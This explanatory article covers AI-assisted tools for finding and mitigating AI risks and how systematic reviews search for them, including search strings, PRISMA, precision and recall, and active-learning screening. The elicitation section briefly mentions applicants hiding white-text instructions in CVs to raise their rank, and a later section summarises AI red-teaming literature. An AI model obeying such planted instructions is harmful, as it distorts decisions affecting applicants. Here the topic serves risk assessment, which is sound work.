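# AI tools for finding, analysing and reducing the risks of AI systems, and how systematic reviews survey them

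## What these tools do and how reviews look for them

AI-assisted risk tools are programs that use a language model or another kind of machine learning to help people find, estimate or reduce the harms an AI system might cause. A developer might type in a short description of a planned chatbot and get back a list of ways it could hurt its users. Another tool might send the finished chatbot thousands of test messages and count the dangerous replies. Part of the demand for these tools comes from law. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) point out in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* that the European Union's AI Act makes systematic risk assessment mandatory, and that predicting how an AI system will affect people is difficult and takes time away from other work.

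Researchers have also tried to collect these tools in literature reviews. The tools are hard to search for because people use "AI risk tool" for largely unrelated things. The reviews differ a good deal in what they can establish.

### AI risks, and the tools that use AI on them

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI risk as the possibility that the development, deployment or use of AI leads to something unfortunate, and a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". Both definitions are adapted from the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body.

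The phrase "something unfortunate" doesn't specify who is affected. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compare two international standards that differ on this point. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. If a company buys hiring software, it might miss its recruitment target, which is a risk under ISO 31000, whereas the risk under Guide 51 is that the software harms an applicant. The Guide 51 definition fits AI-assisted risk tools. Ziosi and colleagues similarly count a measure as mitigation only if it lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. Insurance would not count, because it moves the cost to someone else without making the applicant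 better off.

An AI-assisted risk tool applies AI to the risks of AI systems, as when a team has a language model draft a list of harms a new chatbot could cause. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), simulated agents in a network produce a set of risks for human teams to build on. The researchers gave six teams a report of these risks and five teams a report with the same number of risks from human AI practitioners. All eleven teams then used the Futures Wheel, a workshop method in which people write a development in the middle of a page and add rings of consequences around it. The teams that started from the simulated agents' risks identified more risks in the outer rings, which hold the consequences of consequences. The sample was small, though, and a longer list of risks is not necessarily better.

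Applying AI to other kinds of risk is a much larger business. Banks use machine learning to catch fraud, and companies use it to plan for uncertain futures. Govers and colleagues describe two commercial platforms for such planning, Futures Platform and 4Strat's Foresight Strategy Cockpit, both of which have AI features for identifying risks. A customer could also enter an AI product as the risk to assess, so whether a platform counts as a tool for AI risk depends as much on how it is used as on the software.

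Some aids for dealing with AI risks contain no AI. Judgement Call is a card game in which players work with imaginary user reviews of an AI product, good and bad, to explore why people might react that way. The Responsible & Inclusive Cards contain questions about whom a system might affect. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, gives organisations a structure for the whole process. These aids are a useful comparison for AI tools because, as Govers and colleagues observe, a structured method might be enough on its own. If a tool with a language model works better than a blank page, the improvement may come from the tool's structure, and the model may add little.

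Tools from different categories can also be used together. For example, Microsoft publishes an impact assessment template, a document for people to fill in, and its Azure AI Foundry software can generate reports that supply information for it.

### Elicitation, analysis and mitigation

The example here is a hypothetical program that ranks job applications. A company gets 500 applications for a post. The program ranks them by how well each CV matches the job advertisement, and the recruiter reads the top thirty.

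**Risk elicitation** means listing the harms that an AI system might cause. An elicitation tool takes in a *use case*, a description of what the system is for, who uses it and where. A short use case might be that a program ranks applications for office jobs, and recruiters at a mid-sized company use it to decide whom to interview. The tool then lists possible harms. Applicants who took time off to care for a parent might be ranked near the bottom. Applicants might hide instructions in white text to raise their own rank. Recruiters might stop reading applications ranked below thirtieth, so that nobody notices mistakes. Because the tool works only from a description, nobody yet knows whether any of these things happen.

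**Risk analysis** means estimating or measuring how likely and how severe a listed harm is. An analysis tool takes in one of the harms and some evidence about the system or access to it. For the career-break harm, it could take 1,000 CVs, write a second version of each that differs only in an eighteen-month gap, run both versions through the program, and return the average change in rank and the number of people who fell out of the top thirty. A simpler tool would skip the program and have a language model rate the harm as "likely" or "unlikely" from the description. Both count as analysis, but only the measurement is evidence about this particular program. The rating is at best an informed guess about programs of its kind. Severity needs judgement in either case, because losing one interview is a nuisance, but losing one at every employer that bought the program could keep someone out of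 work.

A mitigation tool takes a known harm as input and either gives advice or intervenes directly. It might advise the company to remove employment dates from CVs before the program ranks them. Or it might check the program's output and withhold from the recruiter any ranking whose written explanation mentions a career break. Advice reduces the risk only if somebody acts on it, so testing whether the advice reads well does not show whether it reduces the risk.

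Ziosi and colleagues, following the ISO standards, divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Elicitation tools help with identification. During evaluation, someone decides whether a risk is acceptable, using criteria the organisation set during planning. A tool can show that a career break moves an applicant down forty places on average, but whether that is tolerable depends on what the company, its regulator and its applicants will accept.

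### The machine-learning parts

A few components turn up again and again in these tools.

A **language model** is a model trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt, which is the instruction and material that a user or another program supplies. It builds its reply piece by piece, each time predicting what could plausibly come next. This makes it good at suggesting realistic harms from a system that its training text did not cover, but also means that a fluent, specific reply can be false.

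**Text similarity** is a number for how close two passages are in meaning. A common method converts each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between vectors *a* and *b*,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Ranks CVs" and "sorts job applicants" have no word in common and would still score fairly high.

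**Retrieval** uses such a score to compare a query with every document in a collection. The program passes the most similar documents to a language model, which can then base its answer on them. For the ranking program, a tool might fetch press reports of past AI incidents in hiring. The answer can only be as good as the collection, and a document with similar wording may describe a quite different system.

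A **classifier** assigns each input a label from a fixed set, such as "mentions the applicant's age" and "does not mention it". Developers usually train one on examples that people have labelled, though a language model can do the same job if the prompt lists the labels.

An **LLM judge** is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other systems. A researcher could show it two lists of harms for the ranking program and ask which is more specific. This is far cheaper than paying experts to read hundreds of lists. But the judge may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the lists, so its scores are more reliable when the researcher has checked some of them against human ratings.

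### How a systematic review proceeds

A systematic review follows a stated, repeatable procedure for finding, selecting and summarising studies. The method developed in medicine. *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), the opening chapter of the health-research organisation Cochrane's handbook, explains that reviews use such a procedure because searching for and selecting studies ad hoc introduces bias.

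A systematic review begins with a question. When the question is whether something works, reviewers usually specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. In a review of elicitation tools, the population might be teams that build AI systems, the intervention a tool that uses a language model to list harms, the comparison the same task done with a paper template, and the outcome the number of serious harms the team finds.

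Reviewers next write a protocol, a document that fixes the question, the criteria for including studies and the planned methods before the review starts. It is meant to stop reviewers who already know the studies from choosing criteria that favour the results they like. Medical researchers consider a protocol essential, but engineering researchers mostly work without one. Hillis, Bagheri and Marshall, in *The Role of Protocol Papers, Scoping Reviews, and Systematic Reviews*, cite a sample of 3,066 systematic reviews in engineering, 99% of which had no registered protocol. They also searched IEEE Xplore, a large engineering database, for review protocols, and only 16 of the 100 results were actual protocols. Many of the rest described a "protocol" inside the finished review, too late to constrain the reviewers. Research on AI-assisted risk tools appears largely in computing venues, so readers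 will often be unable to check whether a review's criteria changed after it started.

For the search itself, reviewers enter a search string into one or more databases. A simple one would be

("language model" OR "generative AI") AND (harm OR risk) AND (tool OR system).

Adding a term with OR returns more results, and adding one with AND returns fewer. This string would return papers on fraud detection and corporate planning along with the tools that the reviewers want, and it would miss a paper that uses only the phrase "anticipating negative impacts". Reviewers therefore add *snowballing*, which means following the references and citations of studies they have already found. They may also search *grey literature*, such as company reports and software pages, because a commercial tool may have no academic paper.

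Databases return records, usually a title and an abstract. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the record from the report (the document itself) and the study (the investigation behind it). If the makers of a tool describe one experiment in a preprint, a conference paper and a thesis, there are three reports and one study, and a reviewer who misses this will count the same evidence three times.

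Reviewers then screen the studies, first by title and abstract and then by full text. Lasserson and colleagues want at least two people to select studies and extract data independently, to catch errors, and Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to do alone. During extraction, reviewers copy the same facts from every study into a standard form, recording what the tool takes in, who tested it and what they tested it against. In *Clarifying differences between reviews within evidence ecosystems*, Gough, Thomas and Oliver (2019) have reviewers appraise each study's quality and relevance before the last stage, synthesis, when they combine the findings to answer the question. Synthesis can be statistical if the studies measured the same thing in comparable ways; otherwise it is a reasoned account in words.

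### Scoping reviews, mapping studies and rapid scans

A systematic review typically takes one to two years, according to *Cochrane Rapid Reviews Methods Group to play a leading role*, and not every question needs one. A scoping review also searches systematically, but it aims to map what exists on a subject. In *Systematic review or scoping review?*, Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018) recommend scoping reviews for finding out what types of evidence a field has, how researchers use a concept or where the gaps lie, and systematic reviews for finding out whether a practice is effective. Scoping reviews generally don't assess bias in the included studies, which limits what readers can conclude from them. "Which AI-assisted risk tools exist?" suits a scoping review well, and Govers and colleagues ran one that ended with eight studies. A tool's inclusion in such a review shows that somebody built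 and described it, but a review of whether the tools work also needs to assess bias in the studies.

A mapping study, the form common in software engineering, builds a classification scheme and counts the publications in each category, as Petersen, Feldt and colleagues describe it. A map of AI-assisted risk tools could have rows for elicitation, analysis and mitigation and columns for the kind of test used on each tool, and an empty cell would show a gap. The procedure varies. In *Guidelines for conducting systematic mapping studies in software engineering*, Petersen, Vakkalanka and Kuzniarz (2015) found that many mapping studies combine several sets of guidelines because the guidelines recommend different things.

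Review types are not named consistently. Campbell, Tricco and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping reviews, scoping reviews, and evidence and gap maps (EGMs)*, cite a catalogue of 48 review types and show that authors often treat "scoping" and "mapping" as the same thing. They would prefer to keep "mapping" for reviews that sort studies into categories fixed beforehand, and to let scoping reviewers develop categories as they read. They argue that without fixed categories, reviewers infer the research gaps themselves, and a team that plans further research has an interest in finding a gap that its own project would fill. This warning matters in computing, where a review is often the opening part of a paper that goes on to present a new tool.

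Rapid reviews follow the same steps as a systematic review but deliberately shorten some of them. Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer‐Streit (2026), in *Rapid Reviews*, allow up to six months. Two people might screen the first 20% of the records together, and if they agree closely enough, one of them can screen the rest alone. The usual threshold is a score of at least 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

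The *rapid evidence scan* by Saeri and colleagues uses a looser method. They picked 13 prominent frameworks for AI risk mitigation from 2023 to 2025 by following references and searching for well-known authors and organisations, and screened them informally. They extracted 831 mitigations, 815 of which fitted the classification they built along the way. They tried using language models for the extraction but went back to doing it by hand because the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted mitigations. The scan is a useful inventory of what influential documents propose. Because the team chose the documents for their prominence, the counts are not a measure of how common each mitigation is in the wider literature. The team also did not test whether the mitigations work.

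### What PRISMA asks for

Many reviews state that they followed PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses), a checklist of 27 items that a review article should report. Under the current version, by Page and colleagues, reviewers should report the full search strategy for every database, including all filters, and the date of the last search. Under the 2009 version, they needed to report the strategy for only one database. They should also state how many people screened each record, whether those people worked independently and what automation they used. A flow diagram gives the number of records at each stage, from the first search to the final set. Reviewers should name the studies that looked eligible but were excluded, explain why, and state whether they registered the review.

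With these details, a reader can repeat the search and dispute individual exclusions. But PRISMA is a standard for reporting, so a team can follow it fully and still have done a poor search. Page and colleagues warn against using it to judge how well a team conducted a review. It was written mainly for reviews of health interventions, and there is a separate extension for scoping reviews.

### Precision, recall and F1

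Evaluations of classifiers, retrieval systems and literature searches often use the same three measures. Suppose the job-ranking program attaches a written reason to each of 200 rankings, and the company adds a classifier to flag reasons that refer to the applicant's age. Suppose also that people then read all 200 reasons and find 20 that do.

| | Refers to age | Does not refer to age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
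| Flagged | 15 (true positives, TP) | 15 (false positives, FP) | 30 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives, FN) | 165 (true negatives, TN) | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 15 / 30 = 0.50.

Recall is the share of all correct items that the classifier flagged:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 15 / 20 = 0.75.

F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

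F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60.

A classifier that flagged every reason would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those two is 0.55, which looks respectable, while F1 is about 0.18. Accuracy, the share of all 200 decisions that were right, is an even worse guide. The original classifier's accuracy is 180 out of 200, or 90%, and a classifier that never flagged anything would score the same.

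Reviewers tend to accept low precision in a literature search for the sake of recall, because an irrelevant result takes only a few minutes to read, while a relevant study that the search misses is left out without anyone noticing. They can only estimate recall, since nobody has the complete list of relevant studies. One partial check is to collect some relevant papers by other means and see whether the search string finds them.

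Elicitation tools have the same problem, because nobody has a complete list of the harms that the job-ranking program could cause. Researchers can use a list written by experts instead, but if the tool finds a real harm that the experts missed, that harm counts as a false positive.

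## A search that went from 104 records to eight studies

Before running workshops on AI help for teams, Govers and colleagues reviewed existing AI tools for impact assessment. They searched the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore for AI methods, up to July 2025, that generate benefits, risks or mitigations of AI. ACM and IEEE are the big professional societies in computing and electrical engineering, and each database holds mostly its own society's publications. The paper's appendix includes the full search string, so readers can work out roughly what it would have found and missed.

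### Five blocks joined by AND

The string has five blocks of terms. Govers and colleagues do not name the blocks, so the labels on the left are only descriptions.

| Block | Alternatives within the block |
|---|---|
| AI risk | "AI risk", "artificial intelligence safety", "AI system failure", "AI incident", "AI hazards", "AI vulnerabilities" |
| Finding risks | identification, elicitation, detection, exploration, scenario analysis, risk analysis, hazard analysis |
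| Reducing risks | mitigation, response strategy, intervention, remediation, risk control |
| Type of product | tool, framework, interactive system, decision support system, design aid, analysis platform |
| Way of working | human-in-the-loop, brainstorming, collaborative, co-creative, explanation, exploratory |

The search joins the terms within a block with OR and the blocks with AND, so a database returns a paper only if the paper contains at least one term from every block. For example, a paper about using a language model to list the ways a hiring program could harm applicants may contain no term for reducing risks if it never discusses prevention, and the search would then miss it.

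Each extra block excludes some relevant papers. If every block let through 90% of them and the losses were independent, five blocks would let through 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 70% per block, they would let through only 17%. In real searches the losses are not independent, but they still accumulate.

How strict the string is also depends on which part of a paper the database searches, and the appendix does not specify this. Few 200-word abstracts contain a term from each of the five blocks, but the string is fairly lenient when applied to the full text of a twenty-page paper, where words like "tool", "detection" and "explanation" turn up in passing.

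The search string has no block for AI as a method, so a study of a printed checklist for AI risks could match all five blocks as easily as a study of a language model used for the same purpose. The same appendix contains a second string, for AI help with brainstorming in any field. Its first block requires "generative AI", "LLM" or "large language model" in the abstract.

Several obvious terms are also missing, including "harm", "responsible AI" and "impact", although the review is about impact assessment. The last block also lacks "team" and "group", which the second string has. This matters because the review's main conclusion is that existing tools help individuals and neglect teamwork, and the search could have missed a tool for groups if its paper used "team" and "workshop" but never "collaborative".

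### From 104 to 20 to 5 to 8

The appendix gives counts for both searches, and the labelled stages of the brainstorming search fit the other one too:

| Stage | AI tools for impact assessment | AI help with brainstorming in any field |
|---|---|---|
| Search string | 104 | 27 |
| After title and abstract screening | 20 | 17 |
| After full-text screening | 5 | 17 |
| After snowballing | 8 | 23 |

Screening can only remove papers, so the rise from five to eight has to come from snowballing.

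The impact-assessment string had a precision of 5/104, or about 5%, so the reviewers read roughly 21 records for each study they kept. That isn't much work, since one person can screen 104 titles and abstracts in a day. The brainstorming string had a precision of 17/27, or 63%, probably in part because it searched only abstracts and required them to mention AI by name.

The search string found five of the eight studies in the final set, or 62.5%. Its recall is the share it found of all suitable studies, including any the reviewers missed, so if twenty existed, its recall was 25%. The string missed three studies that the reviewers found by following citations, so it probably missed others that the citations didn't lead them to.

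### Which of the eight could the string have found?

Three of the eight studies describe AHA!, ExploreGen and RiskRAG, tools that automatically list possible harms or risks from a description of an AI technology or model. Farsight shows prompt writers a tree of affected groups and risks, and AI Design pre-fills impact assessment reports. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) combines risks from many sources into one classification and adds open-source tools for using it. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (Candello, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) reports how people judged the output of a "mitigator", a small language model that rewrites another model's harmful answers. The eighth is the Unified Control Framework by Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman.

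The Unified Control Framework may not be an AI-assisted tool. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes it as fifty risk scenarios and forty-two controls from the company Credo AI, and *UGAF-ITS* (2026) describes it as a set of controls checked against one regulation. Neither description mentions a model that does any of the work. If these descriptions are complete, the study belongs with the checklists, and it shows that a review can include such studies when neither its search string nor its screening requires AI as the method.

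Govers and colleagues do not say which five studies came from the search string, so what follows is inferred from titles, publishers and two abstracts. The table shows where each study appeared, according to the reference list, and the words in its title closest to the string's first block. arXiv is a repository where researchers post papers before peer review, or without it.

| Study | Publisher | Closest words in the title |
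|---|---|---|
| Bagehorn and colleagues | arXiv | "AI Risk" |
| RiskRAG | ACM | "AI Model Risk" |
| Farsight | ACM | "Responsible AI" |
| AI Design | IEEE | "Responsible Artificial Intelligence", "Impact Assessment" |
| ExploreGen | AAAI Press | "Risks of AI Technologies" |
| AHA! | arXiv | "AI Impact Assessment", "Harms" |
| Candello and colleagues | arXiv | "Risk Mitigation in Generative Models" |
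| Unified Control Framework | arXiv | "AI Governance, Risk Management" |

Judging by publisher, the two databases should contain only RiskRAG, Farsight and AI Design. But five studies passed full-text screening, so at least two of the others must also have had records there. ExploreGen could have come from the ACM library's wider index, which includes other publishers' work. The reviewers may also have found a preprint's published version first.

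Only one of the eight titles contains a phrase from the first block, and that paper is on arXiv, according to the reference list. "Risks of AI" and "AI Model Risk" mean much the same as "AI risk", but a search for that exact phrase would not match either title. A paper's abstract might still contain the phrase.

The abstract by Bagehorn and colleagues matches four of the five blocks with the terms "AI risks", "identification", "mitigation" and "framework". It doesn't match the last block because it uses "collaboration" and the string has "collaborative". The wildcard `collaborat*` would have fixed this by matching both words, since an asterisk stands for any ending in many databases. Govers and colleagues used that wildcard in their brainstorming string.

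The only search term in the abstract by Candello and colleagues is "mitigation". Their full text also contains "AI risks", "detection", "framework" and "collaborative", so a full-text search that treats singular and plural alike would match the paper where an abstract search would not. But the search could not have found the preprint either way, because it ran to July and the preprint is from December 2025. The paper must have been added through a later citation or by somebody who knew of it.

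### Snowballing in practice

Reviewers snowball backward by reading the reference lists of the studies they have kept, and forward by looking up later papers that cite those studies. They screen the new papers they find and repeat both steps on any they keep, until nothing new turns up. Backward snowballing alone is a poor way to find recent tools, because a paper from 2023 cannot cite one from 2025.

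Snowballing follows citations, so it can find a paper that says "envisioning uses" where the search string has "elicitation". But if a review starts from a few papers by one group, snowballing tends to lead to the work that this group reads and cites. A tool from a company or another research community might have no citation link to those papers. Šćepanović and Quercia, two of the three reviewers, co-wrote three of the eight studies (AI Design, ExploreGen and RiskRAG). The selection may still have been fair, because the group has published a lot on the subject.

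In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of AI safety research, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reduced this problem by choosing their starting papers separately. They found 2,666 records in databases and another 117 by snowballing from eleven influential papers, and kept 383 in all.

### A broader string and a web search

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, mapped the frameworks that organisations use to assess AI risks. Their search string, from November 2022, requires a word for AI or machine learning, either "impact" or "risk", and some form of "assess", "evaluate", "measure", "mitigate" or "manage".

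This string contains no exact phrases for AI risk, so it would match "risks of AI technologies". A record needs only "assess" or "mitigate" to match, whereas Govers and colleagues require a term for each activity. Four of the sixteen frameworks that Xia and colleagues kept, including Microsoft's impact assessment template, do not cover mitigation, so a string that requires a mitigation term could miss them.

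They also searched more places: ScienceDirect, Springer and Google Scholar as well as ACM and IEEE for academic papers, and Google Search for industry frameworks. They then excluded the academic papers, saying these either discussed the industry frameworks or gave too little detail about how to assess a risk. Nine of the sixteen frameworks come from government agencies. Thirteen set out a procedure, and all thirteen use some kind of questionnaire. The European Union's and Canada's are interactive web tools that calculate scores from the user's answers using a formula, not machine learning.

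The wide search of the grey literature produced a useful set of checklists but apparently no AI-assisted tools. This is partly because the search took place in the month ChatGPT came out, and partly because of the exclusion rule, which would remove most of the eight studies in the later review because they are research papers. A review of AI-assisted tools needs to cover academic papers as well as grey literature, because a research prototype may be described only in a paper.

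In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) appear to describe the same search. They cite the mapping study as the first phase of their project, list nearly the same terms and end with the same number of frameworks. They add that forward and backward snowballing brought in 63 studies, and that they then scored each item for quality, giving it 1, 0.5 or 0 points on each criterion. Academic papers needed at least 2 out of 4 points, and grey literature needed at least 3 out of 6. Sixteen items remained, all grey literature, and five of those supplied the 382 questions the team used to build its question bank.

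In PRISMA's terms these are two reports of one study, so they don't count as two independent searches that agree. The reports also explain the absence of academic papers differently. Xia and colleagues describe a decision to leave them out, while Lee and colleagues describe a quality threshold, so readers need both reports for the full explanation.

### Two meanings of "red teaming"

Some useful search terms also return papers from a second literature. A red team is a group that plays the attacker to find weaknesses, a term that computer security took from the military. Al-Azzawi, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks*, point out that "AI red teaming" has two meanings. A technology company may attack its own systems to expose their weaknesses, or a red team may use AI to attack a technical system or the people who use it.

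Their own scoping review covers the use of AI to carry out attacks. They searched Google Scholar and a library catalogue for "AI red teaming" along with terms such as "offensive cyber operations", and narrowed 471 records to eleven studies. The attacks in those studies targeted data, passwords, web addresses, social media profiles and details of computer systems. These studies don't help a team test its chatbot for dangerous answers, but a search for "AI red teaming" retrieves both kinds of work.

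Using NOT to exclude words such as "network" or "phishing" can remove relevant papers. For example, a paper on testing a chatbot might mention phishing as something the chatbot should refuse to help with. It is safer to require a term for the target, such as "language model" or "chatbot", close to "red team", and to check during screening what the attack is aimed at.

The search in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) was too broad because it used too few ANDs. It joined nineteen terms with OR, including simply "automated", so an open-access computing paper on automated irrigation would qualify. The search returned 41,460 records in the ACM library and 1.25 million in Google Scholar. The reviewers kept only the top 500 to 1,000 from each of five databases, 4,340 in total, so the databases' ranking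 determined much of the selection.

The reviewers report that publications on automated red teaming rose from 376 in 2022 to 569 in 2023 and 2,043 in 2024, then fell to 1,352 in 2025. These counts add up to exactly 4,340, so they seem to describe the top results of a very loose search and are weak evidence that research on red teaming grew. The reviewers also found well-known collections of labelled images that they acknowledge are not directly related to red teaming.

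### Building a better string

A better search string for AI-assisted risk tools can start from the titles of the eight studies. Splitting "AI risk" into two blocks, one for AI and one for risk, harm or impact, matches seven of them. Farsight's title doesn't contain "risk", "harm" or "impact", so the string also needs "responsible AI".

But AI and "risk" in the same abstract would also describe thousands of papers on predicting heart disease or loan defaults. Many databases have a proximity operator for this, often written NEAR/3, which requires two terms to lie within about three words of each other:

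```
( (AI OR "artificial intelligence" OR
   "language model*" OR "generative model*")
  NEAR/3 (risk* OR harm* OR impact* OR hazard* OR incident*) )
OR "responsible AI" OR "responsible artificial intelligence"
```

All eight titles match this block. It would still return papers on "the impact of AI on radiology", but far fewer of them than a plain AND would.

The next block is for AI as the method:

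```
"language model*" OR LLM* OR "generative AI" OR
"machine learning" OR "AI-assisted" OR automat*
```

The search string works less well than it seems to, because it can require two ideas to appear together but cannot specify which one acts on the other. For example, the abstract by Bagehorn and colleagues contains "generative AI" in a sentence about the risks that generative AI creates. The person who screens the record therefore has to decide whether AI helps to find, analyse or reduce the risks.

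The last block covers the activity, with elicitation, analysis and mitigation as alternatives so that a tool needs only one of them:

```
identif* OR elicit* OR anticipat* OR envision* OR
brainstorm* OR assess* OR measur* OR mitigat*
```

Many tools generate harms, but adding `generat*` to the search would let through every paper on generative AI, because the wildcard also matches "generative".

The search now joins three blocks with AND, without the earlier blocks for "tool" and "collaborative". Nearly all irrelevant papers contain a word like "tool" or "framework", so requiring one excludes relevant papers and saves little reading. The "collaborative" block only makes sense for a review of teamwork. The search should cover titles, abstracts and keywords, and a separate string is better for red teaming.

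Half of the eight studies are cited as arXiv papers, so a search for tools of this kind should include arXiv. Srivastava and colleagues left it out because its papers have not been through peer review, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh admitted only influential preprints, through snowballing. Requiring peer review delays entries to a list of existing tools by months or years, though it is a reasonable filter for some questions. Those compiling the list can instead record which papers are preprints. Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes that cover many publishers, would pick up journals and conferences outside ACM and IEEE. The search string also needs translating for each database, because operators differ and some search forms have no NEAR operator.

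A broader search will return many more than 104 records, which is one reason some reviewers now use machine learning to help screen records.

### Testing the string

The first test uses relevant papers that reviewers have found by other means, such as asking experts. The reviewers check that each paper is in the database, because no string can find one that isn't. They then run the string to see which papers it misses and which block excludes each one.

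The eight titles shaped the new string, so they can't fairly test it. Reviewers should set aside some known papers for testing before they choose terms. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* played no part in shaping this string. Its title matches the first block ("AI Risks") and the third ("Brainstorm"), but not the method block, because its word for the AI is "agents". The abstract may well contain "language model". If it doesn't, the reviewers would have to consider adding `agent*`.

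A second person can also find mistakes that whoever wrote the search string no longer sees. Before running the final search, reviewers should have a colleague, ideally a librarian, check the string with the PRESS (Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies) checklist. It covers whether the string reflects the question, whether AND and OR are in the right places, and whether synonyms, spelling variants or the database's own subject headings are missing. It also covers typing errors and unnecessary limits. Such a colleague would probably have asked Govers and colleagues about "harm". The string that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh print includes `decomission*` with a single m, which would not match "decommissioning". The error probably had little effect on their search, because the term is one of many alternatives.

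PRISMA-S extends PRISMA with sixteen items on reporting a search. PRISMA already requires the full search strategy and the date. Under PRISMA-S, reviewers should also report the number of records from each source, how they searched citations, how they removed duplicates and whether anyone peer-reviewed the search string. Govers and colleagues give the databases, the string and the month, but not the searched fields or the number of records per database. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh state that they searched titles, abstracts and author keywords and finished on 1 November 2023. For a Google search, reviewers should also note how many pages of results they read, because the ranking can change with date, place and user.

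None of this shows how many relevant studies remain unfound. Two independent searches can give an estimate, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the first search finds *n*₁ relevant studies, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* studies are in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose a database search found 24 relevant studies, snowballing from separately chosen papers found 18, and 12 were in both. The database search found 12 of the 18 studies from snowballing, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the relevant studies, then 24 is two thirds of the total, *N*, so *N* = 24 × 18 / 12 = 36. Together the two searches found 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 studies, so about six are missing.

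The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If only 9 studies were in both searches, *N* would be 48 instead of 36. It also assumes that finding a study in one search doesn't change its chance of turning up in the other. Well-known papers with obvious titles tend to turn up in both, which makes *m* too large and *N* too small. The estimate would also still be 36 if there were another fourteen studies that neither search could find because of their unusual wording and few citations.

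Comparing the ACM library with IEEE Xplore would cause the opposite error. They mostly hold different publications, so the overlap is tiny however thorough the searches are. With 10 relevant studies in one, 8 in the other and 1 in both, the formula gives 80, which would mostly reflect how publications are split between the two societies. The formula also can't be used on the 104 records and eight studies of Govers and colleagues, because their snowballing presumably started from papers the search string had already found.

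## Machine learning inside the reviews themselves

A research group led from MIT has used machine learning in two reviews of the literature on AI risks. In the larger review, a program sorted the search results so that people didn't have to read them all. In the other, the researchers used language models to extract items from documents, then went back to extracting them by hand.

### The AI Risk Repository

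*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers existing classifications of AI risks into one database. Combining them was worthwhile because the average classification covered only eight of the team's final 24 kinds of risk.

Their search string required a term for AI, a term such as "risk" or "harm", and one of "framework", "review" or "taxonomy". They ran it on 4 April 2024 in Scopus and on seven preprint servers, including arXiv. The search returned 13,171 records, and snowballing and expert suggestions brought the total to 17,288 unique records.

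People screened 7,945 of the 17,288 records and never looked at the other 9,343. They then assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43, of which 21 came from the database search, 13 from snowballing and nine from experts. One of the researchers screened everything from snowballing and experts, so the unread records must all have come from the databases, where they made up about 71% of the results.

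### How active learning orders the records

The team screened with ASReview, an open-source program based on *active learning*. In active learning, a program chooses which items a person should label next and uses each new label to improve its later choices. In the Repository, it worked like this:

1. Two reviewers each labelled a random 1% of the search results as relevant or irrelevant, 264 records in total.
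2. ASReview trained a classifier on these labels.
3. The classifier scored every unread record for how likely it was to be relevant, and ASReview ranked the records by score.
4. The reviewer read the title and abstract at the top of the ranking and labelled the record.
5. ASReview trained the classifier again with the new label, re-ranked the remaining records and showed the reviewer the next one.

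The last two steps repeat until the reviewer decides to stop. The reviewers first did a trial, in which they agreed on 21 of 23 records. They then worked separately, each with their own copy of the records.

A classifier needs numbers, so ASReview first has to convert each abstract. The default method is TF-IDF, which in its basic form gives each word in an abstract the score

TF-IDF = *tf* × log(*N* / *n*),

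where *tf* is how often the word occurs in that abstract, *N* is the number of abstracts and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every abstract scores zero, because log 1 = 0. "Risk" would score low in this search and "taxonomy" somewhat higher. A naive Bayes classifier then works out which words are more common in the relevant abstracts and combines this into one score per record.

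The method suits a search for classifications, which tend to use words like "taxonomy" and "categories". It would probably do worse in a search for AI-assisted risk tools. Papers about AI that finds risks and papers about the risks of AI contain much the same words, and TF-IDF ignores word order.

### When to stop reading

Active learning saves work only if the reviewers stop before the end of the list. Slattery and colleagues took their stopping rule from Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*. Reviewers stop when all four of these conditions hold:

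- They have found all the key papers that they named beforehand.
- They have screened at least twice as many records as they expect to be relevant in the whole set.
- They have screened more than 10% of the set.
- None of the last 50 records was relevant.

The aim is to find 95% of the relevant records. The second condition adds little when relevant records are rare. If one record in a random sample of 132 were relevant, the estimate for all 13,171 would be about 100, and the second condition would require the reviewers to screen about 200, but the 10% condition already requires more than 1,300.

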